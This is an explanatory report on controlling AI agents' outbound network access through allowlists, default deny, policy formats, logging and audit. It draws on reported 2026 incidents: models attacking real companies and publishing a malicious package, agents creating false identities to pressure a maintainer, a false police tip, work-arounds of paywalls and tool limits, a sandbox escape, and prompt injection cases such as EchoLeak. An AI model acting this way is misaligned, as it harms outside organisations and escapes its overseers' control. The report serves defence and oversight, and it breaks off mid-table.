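# Governing what AI agents can connect to inside organisations: policy, ownership, logging and audit

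## What an AI agent's outbound access is and why organisations govern it

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human involvement. Tools are programs the model can call to do things like fetch web pages, search a calendar or run commands on a computer. Much of this work involves contacting other systems. An agent's outbound access, which network engineers call egress, is its ability to send requests to other systems, directly or through a tool, whether those systems belong to the organisation or to someone else. The system that receives a request is the destination, usually identified by its host name, the readable name at the front of a web address.

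Companies were restricting what their computers could send out long before language models existed. Agents have led them to revisit those restrictions because a single program may now have access to company data, read text that strangers wrote, and choose many of its own destinations while it works. The obvious harm is exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation. But an agent can also do damage without leaking anything, for instance by changing records in a system it had no reason to touch.

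### From the choice of a tool to the packet

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The message goes to the agent's runtime, the conventional program that surrounds the model. The runtime collects what the model will need, including its standing instructions, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and a description of every available tool, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with structured text that names a tool, here the weather service, and the arguments to give it.

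The model only produces that text. The runtime parses the reply, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which may then reply with a request for the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

From the tool call onwards, the agent's traffic looks like that of any other program. The weather tool passes a host name to the operating system, which looks up the matching numerical address through a name server. The tool opens a connection to that address, normally on the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and sets up encryption keys with the server at the other end. The tool then writes its request (a place, a range of dates), and the operating system splits the encrypted bytes into packets, labels each with a source and a destination address, and sends them to the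 network card. The packets cross the organisation's network and probably a firewall before they reach the internet. Some organisations also run a forward proxy, a server through which outbound requests must pass. The tool then connects to the proxy, which opens the outside connection. The addresses on a packet don't show why the model requested the forecast or whether a person asked for it.

Even this small errand probably generates more traffic than the user would guess. If an outside company hosts the model, and the model asks for one tool at a time, the runtime contacts that company three times, once each for the weather call, the spreadsheet call and the closing reply. Each time it sends all the messages so far, so the company also receives whatever the tools have returned. Requests also go to the weather service, the hosted office suite that holds the spreadsheet and the chat service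 that delivers the answer, so one sentence from a user leads to requests to four destinations. Pirch and colleagues list scheduled triggers among the events that start the loop, so an agent may also send requests without a person prompting it.

### The routes out

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, lists their common tools: web browsing, code execution, files and databases, external services such as mail and payments, and messages to other agents. Together with the model's own host and the programs known as tool servers, these make up six main routes to other systems. In the table, API stands for application programming interface, the means by which one program calls another.

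| Route | What opens the connection | Typical destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | The agent's runtime, on every turn of the loop | The company that hosts the model |
| Web fetching and browsing | A fetch tool, or a browser that the agent operates | Any public website |
| Code the agent runs | A script or command that the model has just written | Software repositories, file-sharing sites, internal servers |
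| Tool servers | A separate program, on the same machine or elsewhere | Whatever service the tool server connects to |
| Email and messaging | A mail or chat account | Any recipient |
| Other agents | A messaging channel between agents | Agents elsewhere in the organisation or outside it |

Some of these are much easier to govern than others. The model provider's address is fixed and known, and an agent that relies on it cannot work without it. Code is much harder to govern because a script can try any address the machine can reach. Once the code tool is on a list of approved tools, the list does not constrain what the script does. With email, the agent may connect only to the company's own mail server, which can then send the message on to anyone, so a rule about host names does not control the destination that matters, which is the recipient.

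A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such connections. It may also make its own network connections, which the agent's records may not include. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that tools may act outside what an operator monitors, and that a compromised agent could use them to move data out quietly. An agent can also gain new outbound routes after somebody has approved it. Pirch and colleagues describe marketplaces with over a million "skills", packaged instructions that can come with third-party programs.

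An internal database belongs among the destinations too. To the staff, a customer database in the company's own data centre is inside. To the agent it is one more system at the far end of a connection: a tool looks up a name, connects and sends a query, just as it did for the weather. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, take the same view of networks in general. They count every data source and computing service as a resource to protect, and they hold that a place on the company's own network earns a requester no trust. There is a practical reason to agree with them. To leak customer records, an agent has to make one request that reads the records and another that sends them away, and a control at the internet boundary can act only on the sending. (A database file on the agent's own disk is a different case, since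 opening it sends nothing over the network.)

### Three sources of risk

A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular software project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI agents to download and run a certain program, and the assistant does so. The attack relies on the assistant's web access both to read the instruction and to download the program.

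Written warnings to the model are a weak defence. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. They point out that later text can override any safety guidance the model has read. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the agent may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it. The main argument for enforcing limits on destinations outside the agent is that those limits still hold after an attacker has fooled the model.

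An agent can also overstep without being attacked. The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example closer to outbound access, in which medical details suited to a health application end up with a restaurant-booking service. This example shows a limit of destination rules, because the booking service would presumably be on the agent's allowlist, the list of destinations it may contact. The paper acknowledges that fixed rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved system but not from sharing too much information with an approved one.

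Some agents run without the organisation's knowledge. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools that staff have connected to company systems or data without approval. Staff can do this without meaning any harm. For example, an employee might install an agent on a laptop and give it a mailbox password and a personal key for a model provider. The agent then sends company correspondence to a firm with which the employer has no contract.

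AI agent software is easy to obtain. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users run on their own machines, had passed 360,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026. They also count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in it since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. Stars don't reliably indicate how many copies run on office computers, so the figures show little more than that the software is available.

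An allowlist written for an approved agent does not restrict an unapproved one. A control that applies to every machine can help, such as default deny, which blocks every destination not explicitly permitted. The Australian guidance also recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it, and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. Such a register, which lists each agent's owner, purpose and permissions, is generally called an agent inventory. It catches an unapproved agent only if that agent has to request access from a company system, which an agent working from files already on a laptop may never do.

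### Why the destinations are harder to list in advance

A payroll program contacts the bank, the tax authority and a mail server, and a reviewer can find all three in its settings. Network designers have long relied on connections being this predictable. Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues observed in *SANE*, a 2006 design for company networks, that most office machines contact "a predictable handful of local services", and concluded that an administrator could grant each machine only limited access.

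An agent's model chooses the destination at run time. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding text, the model and the task. According to the Australian guidance, even identical-looking prompts may produce different actions. Agents also often start sub-agents and adopt new tools as they run, according to Tran and colleagues, who regard rules for such behaviour as an open research problem.

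The difference in predictability between agents and conventional software is easy to overstate. A web browser also visits addresses that no administrator foresaw, although a person chooses them and can answer for the choice. An agent with two tools, each tied to one service, is about as predictable in its destinations as a payroll program, even if its model behaves erratically. Most of the uncertainty comes from open-ended tools such as browsing and code execution. The organisation decides whether to supply those tools, so it can limit the uncertainty before anyone writes a network rule.

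### Where outbound control comes from

Some of the earliest corporate firewalls existed mainly to stop data from leaving. Ranum (1992), in *A Network Firewall*, described the gateways between the internet and the private network of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, which connected over 30,000 machines. The key criterion was to prevent unauthorised or unnoticed leaks. The file-transfer gateways let any amount of data in and blocked all data going out. A gateway for remote terminal sessions, still under review at the time, limited outgoing data to 1,200 baud, which was fast enough for typing but too slow to copy files in bulk. Ranum also stated the principle of default deny: "That which is not explicitly permitted is prohibited." The administrators kept their connection logs for more than a year.

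NCSC Ireland's *Ingress & Egress Filtering* defines egress filtering as monitoring, controlling and restricting the traffic that leaves a network, but many firewalls ship with no such restriction. According to Netgate's *Ingress Filtering*, part of the documentation for the pfSense firewall, a rule that lets everything out has become the de facto default in most products because customers expect it. A practitioner's paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, explains that people thought of firewalls as a way to keep intruders out and saw no need to protect the internet from their own trusted staff. Companies that did filter outbound traffic tended to block particular services, such as file sharing, and leave the rest open. An AI agent on such a network has the same open outbound access.

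Researchers meanwhile tried to make the network itself block unwanted traffic. In *Off by Default!*, Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues (2005) proposed that internet routers should forward a packet only if the receiving machine had told the network it would accept it. People now cite the paper as a forerunner of agent controls, which is partly right, but the permission comes from the receiver, so a file-sharing site that accepts traffic from everybody would still have received a stolen file.

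SANE gave the organisation control over which services a machine could reach. At first, a machine on a SANE network could reach only a central controller. Its user had to log in and ask for a named service. If the policy allowed it, the controller issued a capability, an encrypted route that the network's switches would accept until it expired. However, a company had to replace its whole network to use SANE.

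In *Ethane*, Casado, Freedman and colleagues (2007) described a centrally controlled network that could work alongside existing equipment, which they ran for four months with about 300 machines at Stanford University. The first packet of each new connection went to a controller, which checked it against one central policy. If the policy allowed the connection, the controller instructed the switches along the path to carry the rest. The policy file was 132 lines long, and when the team compiled it from the old settings, they often found rules that no longer matched anything on the network. The controller also logged which user and machine were using each address, so an administrator could reconstruct events long afterwards.

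Ethane's policy at Stanford let workstations communicate freely, which shows that a network able to deny connections by default can still run a permissive policy. The team also acknowledged that if machine A may contact B, and B may contact C, then B can relay A's messages to C, a limitation they called hard to solve. An agent that can use a tool server with open internet access is in A's position.

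Zero trust, a term coined by John Kindervag at the research firm Forrester, generalised the approach beyond any one network. Rose and colleagues trace its roots to US defence work and to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that argued in 2004 that a machine's location was no reason to trust it. In their 2020 account, a policy decision point evaluates each request for access to a resource, and an enforcement point applies the decision by opening or refusing the connection. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another. Their account predates today's agents, but it expressly covers applications and other non-human requesters.

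Tran and colleagues combine these ideas in a reference design for agents. They argue that an agent's outbound access should be off by default, and that each task should come with a narrow, revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose. They do not report measurements of how well the design works.

To govern its agents, an organisation needs, besides these mechanisms for refusing requests, a rule that sets out which destinations an agent may contact and an agent owner, a named person who answers for the agent's purpose and access. An enforcement point applies the rule to each request, and a log records the request and the enforcement point's response. An auditor tests the settings and the log against the rule, and the organisation can use the results to measure the remaining risk. A gap in an early step undermines the later ones. An auditor cannot test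 settings against a rule that nobody wrote down, and a proxy log that shows no violations proves little if the agent's code could reach the internet by another path. Ungoverned access is agent access that has no known owner, no enforced rule or no usable record.

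## Incidents in which AI agents reached systems they should not have

Most of the incidents described in detail date from 2026 and happened at organisations that build or test AI models. These organisations measure how well a model can break into computers and keep transcripts, so they can reconstruct events that an ordinary company might never notice. The tests look little like office work, but the incidents had familiar causes: nobody had written a rule, the rule allowed too much, nobody had enforced it, or nobody read the log. Several incidents had two of these causes.

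### A rule that nobody enforced

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three exercises in which its Claude models attacked real organisations. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic meant its models to attack only the simulated machines, and its prompts stated that there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had left the test machines able to reach the open internet without either company knowing.

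Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its invented target, found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four runs. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

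On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. The same firm had built that exercise, which also had an internet connection that it should not have had.

In its July disclosure, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' prompts had said they were offline. It withdrew much of that explanation in its September disclosure, after researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence about permission, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original prompts had specified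 which systems were in scope. A sentence doing so would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it is harder to be confident that it would have helped with Mythos 5.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It acknowledged in July that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the mistake sooner. The rule against internet access existed only in a prompt. A network policy in observe-only mode leaves a similar gap because it records forbidden requests without blocking them.

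Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review first turned up suspicious transcripts. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a new classifier, a program that labels each action as the model attempts it. If a model probes the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), teams Anthropic had reassigned could return to their previous roles only after meeting security criteria.

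### A connection wider than the job

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one capture-the-flag challenge, which the institute ran 122 times, with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It switched off the developers' misuse filters for the same reason.

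In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

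An AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

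None of the agents had to leave the sandbox, the isolated set of machines on which AISI ran them. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes the general point that what the agent was able to do was "simply broader than its intended authority". If the network and an agent's credentials let it do more than anyone intended, it can exceed its authority without breaking anything, and an alarm that monitors only the boundary will not go off. Bhushan, who designs access systems for companies, recommends that permissions narrow at each step from the person to the agent to the tool, and that organisations be able to trace every action to whoever authorised it.

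The diagnosis fits the AISI case well. The remedy is harder to apply, because someone must first state the agents' authority in a form that a machine can check, and AISI had not stated it. It had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended scope.

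AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A company can easily make the same mistake if it approves a connection for good reasons but doesn't review it after a few software updates make the agent much more capable. Recertification, a periodic review in which an owner confirms or withdraws each permission, is meant to catch this.

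Since the incident, AISI has been building finer network controls into its simulated networks, like those it already used in other evaluations. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### A rule that nobody had written

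The largest set of cases outside hacking exercises comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October. It groups the actions into four categories, for most of which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays examples:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude Mythos Preview did this on a university's server after it failed to reach a tool there that it needed for a scientific analysis.
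- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. One of these forms was the police tip described below.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying while it was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

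Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal, and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which the company had given the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Late in the evening of 18 July, the model was working on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for public tips. It wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the tip. The police website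 marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody forwarded it to investigators.

The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions permits anything its author did not think of. Default deny, applied to actions as well as destinations, would have blocked the form unless someone had decided to allow it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip.

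The lack of a rule explains the other three categories less well, because a fee or a limit on a fetch tool is a restriction, and the model worked around it. Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has taken some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and it is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It also built new tooling that blocked every case in the report when the company tested it, though this was a modest test because the cases were already known. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*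 that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how common the behaviour is.

### An isolation boundary that gave way

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the models broke through a working control. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 26 August, and in Bhushan's summary the models circumvented isolation controls and exploited shared infrastructure before they reached outside systems. Bhushan calls this a containment failure and the AISI case an authority failure.

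In another OpenAI case, which emerged in September, an agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, according to *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

An agent can break out of its sandbox even when the organisation has written a good rule and enforced it, which is a reason to keep records where the agent cannot reach them. Such escapes are by far the rarest failure among the documented cases, and a company that worries mainly about them may neglect the connections it has left open itself.

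### Logs that nobody read in time

Anthropic had transcripts of its incidents all along. In the worst case it took about seven months to find the one that mattered.

| Case | First known action | Discovery | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic was assembling transcripts for outside reviewers |
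| Earliest of the cases disclosed on 30 July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic, probably in its wider review of transcripts |
| AISI's agents act on the live internet | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Three days | Security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic |

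The AISI team was the quickest, and it was the only one to find its incident by watching the network. Its alarm went off when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI was using general security monitoring, and thinks monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It was also somewhat lucky, because Tor traffic is conspicuous, while a tip typed into a police web form looks like any other visit to a website.

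Searching transcripts after the event was slow and unreliable. Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts, including those from the January incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, although it came before the October disclosure of the milder cases.

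Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the main incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A plain record of destinations would have listed PyPI regardless of what the model wrote.

The affected organisations noticed very little. In the July cases, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them before it published, and neither had detected anything. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October by the police's account and 8 October by Anthropic's, more than a week after the company had found it. The department called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Several outside controls did work, although nobody had designed them with AI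 agents in mind. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package, the police site's spam filter caught the tip, and a maintainer turned down the suspicious code.

During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. In October, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed Anthropic's openness but argued that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic had already announced an agreement in September for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four break-ins with access to transcripts and staff.

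### Cases from everyday use

In the best-known business cases, the agent gave an outside attacker a way in. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email, files and chats to answer questions. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw and published its account in June 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later act on them and send internal data out without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers. Copilot was authorised to read both the email and the internal files, but it did not reliably keep the two separate.

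In the Salesloft Drift theft, attackers used Drift's access to customer records without any misbehaviour by its AI model. Drift is a chat product for company websites, and many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen the tokens, or digital keys, that Drift used for these connections. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they exported records from a large number of companies and searched them for more passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The access rule was too broad because it let a website chat product export much of a customer database.

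In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, the attackers prepared for months, and their preparations included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That view supports treating an internal agent as one more privileged account that attackers will try to take over.

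In a much smaller case, an agent overstepped in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented in August on an ABC News report about a user who had asked a personal assistant agent to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not undo. ASD advises people to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where those actions may affect other users.

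### What outbound rules would have stopped

Denying internet access by default would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins, because the exercises didn't need it. These cases are the easiest to prevent and, judging by the harm to other organisations, among the most serious.

An allowlist of host names would probably not have stopped the worst action in the AISI case. The agents needed to download tools, so a realistic list would probably have included GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code. To stop that, AISI would have needed a rule that let agents read from GitHub but not write to it, or a person to approve each submission.

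The agent that submitted the police tip had been told to visit pages chosen at random, so nobody could have listed its destinations in advance. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip. The gym assistant and the agent that avoided a state agency's fee both had reason to visit the websites they used, so the control had to come from the websites or from a limit on what the agents could do there. EchoLeak is also hard to prevent by restricting destinations, because the data could leave through Microsoft services that a customer's network has to permit.

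An outbound rule would not have helped the Drift customers, because the attackers used the stolen tokens from their own machines and the records went from Salesforce's cloud to the attackers without crossing the customer's network. Narrower tokens, or a restriction on which addresses could use them, would have helped more. OpenAI's models got past the isolation meant to confine them, and they might also have got past one more rule at the same boundary.

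The laboratory figures are not estimates of how often agents would overstep in business use. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, about a fifth, but its misuse filters were off and its task was to carry out a difficult attack. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its tests indicate that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

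The October cases weaken that reassurance a little. Neither the researcher with the statistics project nor the gym member had asked for an attack. Businesses are also less likely than a laboratory to find out about one. O'Flaherty quotes Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, asking whether an employer would notice if a developer's coding agent, left running on a long task, began to hack another firm. Many employers keep no transcript that would show this, and surveys of how often companies have had such incidents can count only the ones that somebody noticed.

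## How the rules on permitted destinations are written

In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the statement that there was no internet access appeared only in a prompt, where no software could enforce it. To restrict an agent reliably, somebody has to write a policy, a file that lists the permitted destinations and sets what happens to every other request. Microsoft and NVIDIA both publish their formats for these policies. Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building agents, and Microsoft will also run customers' agents on its own servers as "hosted agents". NVIDIA OpenShell is software that runs an agent in a sandbox and passes nearly all its outbound traffic through a proxy.

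### From a task to a list of destinations

Policy writers start with the agent's task. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) uses the example of an invoice agent that looks up vendors and checks payment records. This agent needs access to two business systems, so a reviewer who knows the task can question the addition of a third. If the task were defined only as "help the finance team", the reviewer would have no grounds to object to any system on the list.

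The author then lists every system the agent has to contact. Most of the names are in the settings of the agent's tools, but some tools connect from a place the policy doesn't cover. For example, the software company Treasure AI documents that its voice connector sends requests from the company's connector service, not from the agent's sandbox. These requests appear in the network log as allowed, and a rule that blocks their destination has no effect. Anthropic similarly warns that if a developer sandboxes only the commands run by its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent's file tools and tool servers still run directly on the developer's machine. It therefore helps to note beside each destination which program makes the connection, and from where.

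Sorting the list of permitted destinations by type helps, because a payroll system and a public website need different rules. Microsoft has built some of this sorting into its SRE Agent, which helps staff run cloud systems. The agent's network settings have separate switches for remote tool servers, package registries (public libraries of software components, such as PyPI), code repositories and any other hosts the customer names. Each switch sets the route for that category's traffic. Microsoft suggests starting with the categories the agent needs and tightening them later.

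The model API is the simplest type of destination, with one fixed host name that only the agent's runtime needs to contact. Business APIs, such as a finance or ticketing system, also have fixed names, but an agent usually needs only a few of their operations. Rules for package registries have to separate downloading from publishing. A sample rule in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lists only the two hosts that Python's installers download from. PyPI accepts new packages at a different host, so an agent under this rule could install software but could not do what Claude Mythos 5 did and publish a malicious package. Adding a wildcard for every host under pypi.org would let the agent publish as well.

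Internal systems belong on the list too. The open web is harder to cover because nobody can list every site on it. Whoever writes the rules should first decide whether the task requires open browsing, because that affects what else the agent can safely access.

### What a rule can specify

A complete rule for the invoice agent might read: "Until 31 March, the invoice agent may use its payment-lookup program to read records in the payments area of the finance host, on port 443, sending no company data except an invoice number, to check whether a payment has gone out." This specifies the agent's identity, host, port (a numbered channel on the receiving machine), HTTP method (the verb that opens a web request, such as GET to read or POST to submit), path (the part of the address after the host name), calling program, permitted data, purpose and expiry date.

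The published formats cover only part of this. In the table, the Foundry column shows the fields that Imam's example uses. Azure sandboxes, described in Microsoft's *Control egress*, are a separate Microsoft product for running code in isolation. The OpenShell column follows NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*.

| Field | Foundry hosted agents | Azure sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
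| Agent identity | Outside the rule: the agent's definition points to a policy | Outside the rule: each sandbox has a policy | Outside the rule: each sandbox has a policy |
| Host | Yes | Yes, with wildcards | Yes, with limited wildcards |
| Port | No | No | Yes, required |
| HTTP method | No | Optional | Optional |
| Path | No | Optional | Optional |
| Calling program | No | No | Yes, required |
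| Permitted data | No | No | Only some parts of a request, such as search terms in the address |
| Purpose | Only a name for the rule | Only a name for the rule | Only a name for the rule |
| Expiry date | No | No | No |

The rule doesn't name the agent it applies to, so even a correct rule has no effect until an administrator attaches the policy to the agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, which predates the outbound rules but covers the same kind of policy, describes two easy mistakes: if the agent's definition omits the policy setting, the agent runs with no guardrail, and if the setting is there but names no policy, the agent gets Microsoft's default one. Either mistake would presumably leave the invoice agent without its two-host list, so an administrator should read the definition back after deployment, as Microsoft recommends.

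Wildcards save work but make a rule hard to review, so Imam advises starting with exact host names. OpenShell accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a host name, and it refuses to load a policy that permits every host or every host ending in ".com".

Methods and paths allow for finer rules, such as the read-only access to GitHub that would have helped in the AISI case. A sample policy published by NVIDIA lets the agent read anything available to it through GitHub's API, write freely to one repository (a project's store of code), and only create or edit issues (entries in a list of bugs and requests) in another. Methods and paths aren't always enough, because GitHub also has an interface that uses a query language called GraphQL, where reading a file and deleting a repository can both be POST requests to the same path. OpenShell has to parse the query to tell them apart, and the sample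 policy explicitly denies deletions.

Tool servers raise the same difficulty because one server may offer both a search function and a delete function. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid* (November 2026) announces a network service that can permit some of a tool server's functions and block others, and that applies rules based on the requesting program's verified identity.

OpenShell also requires whoever writes a rule to name the program that may make each connection. In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the OpenClaw agent inside OpenShell, the software checks the program's location and a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent*. This prevents a freshly downloaded program from using a permission meant for the package installer. The check is less useful when the named program runs scripts. For example, one of NVIDIA's sample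 rules lists Node, which runs JavaScript, so any JavaScript the agent writes would connect as Node.

The order of rules can also change their effect. In Azure sandboxes, the first rule that matches a request decides the outcome, so a rule that allows all of a company's hosts will override a later rule that denies one of them. In OpenShell, a rule that denies an endpoint overrides one that allows it, regardless of their order.

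The three missing fields at the bottom of the table matter most for governance. Tran and colleagues wanted every permission to specify two of them, the type of data and the purpose. Whoever writes the policy can record the purpose and the expiry date in the agent inventory or in a comment in the file, but the software will not act on them. A permission that somebody needed for two weeks will therefore still work two years later unless a person removes it. Removal can also take time to have an effect. When an administrator updates an OpenShell policy, the new rules apply to the next connection or request, and some long-lived connections stay open.

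### The invoice agent in observe-only and enforced mode

Imam's policy for the invoice agent has a default action of deny, one rule that allows the finance host and another that allows the vendor host. It starts in "Audit", Microsoft's name for observe-only mode. Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar upload link in a document and tries to send a file there. No rule covers the link's host, so the default action applies. In observe-only mode the file still goes out, and the log shows that the policy would have denied the request. In enforced mode the request fails.

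| What the agent tries to do | Observe-only mode | Enforced mode |
|---|---|---|
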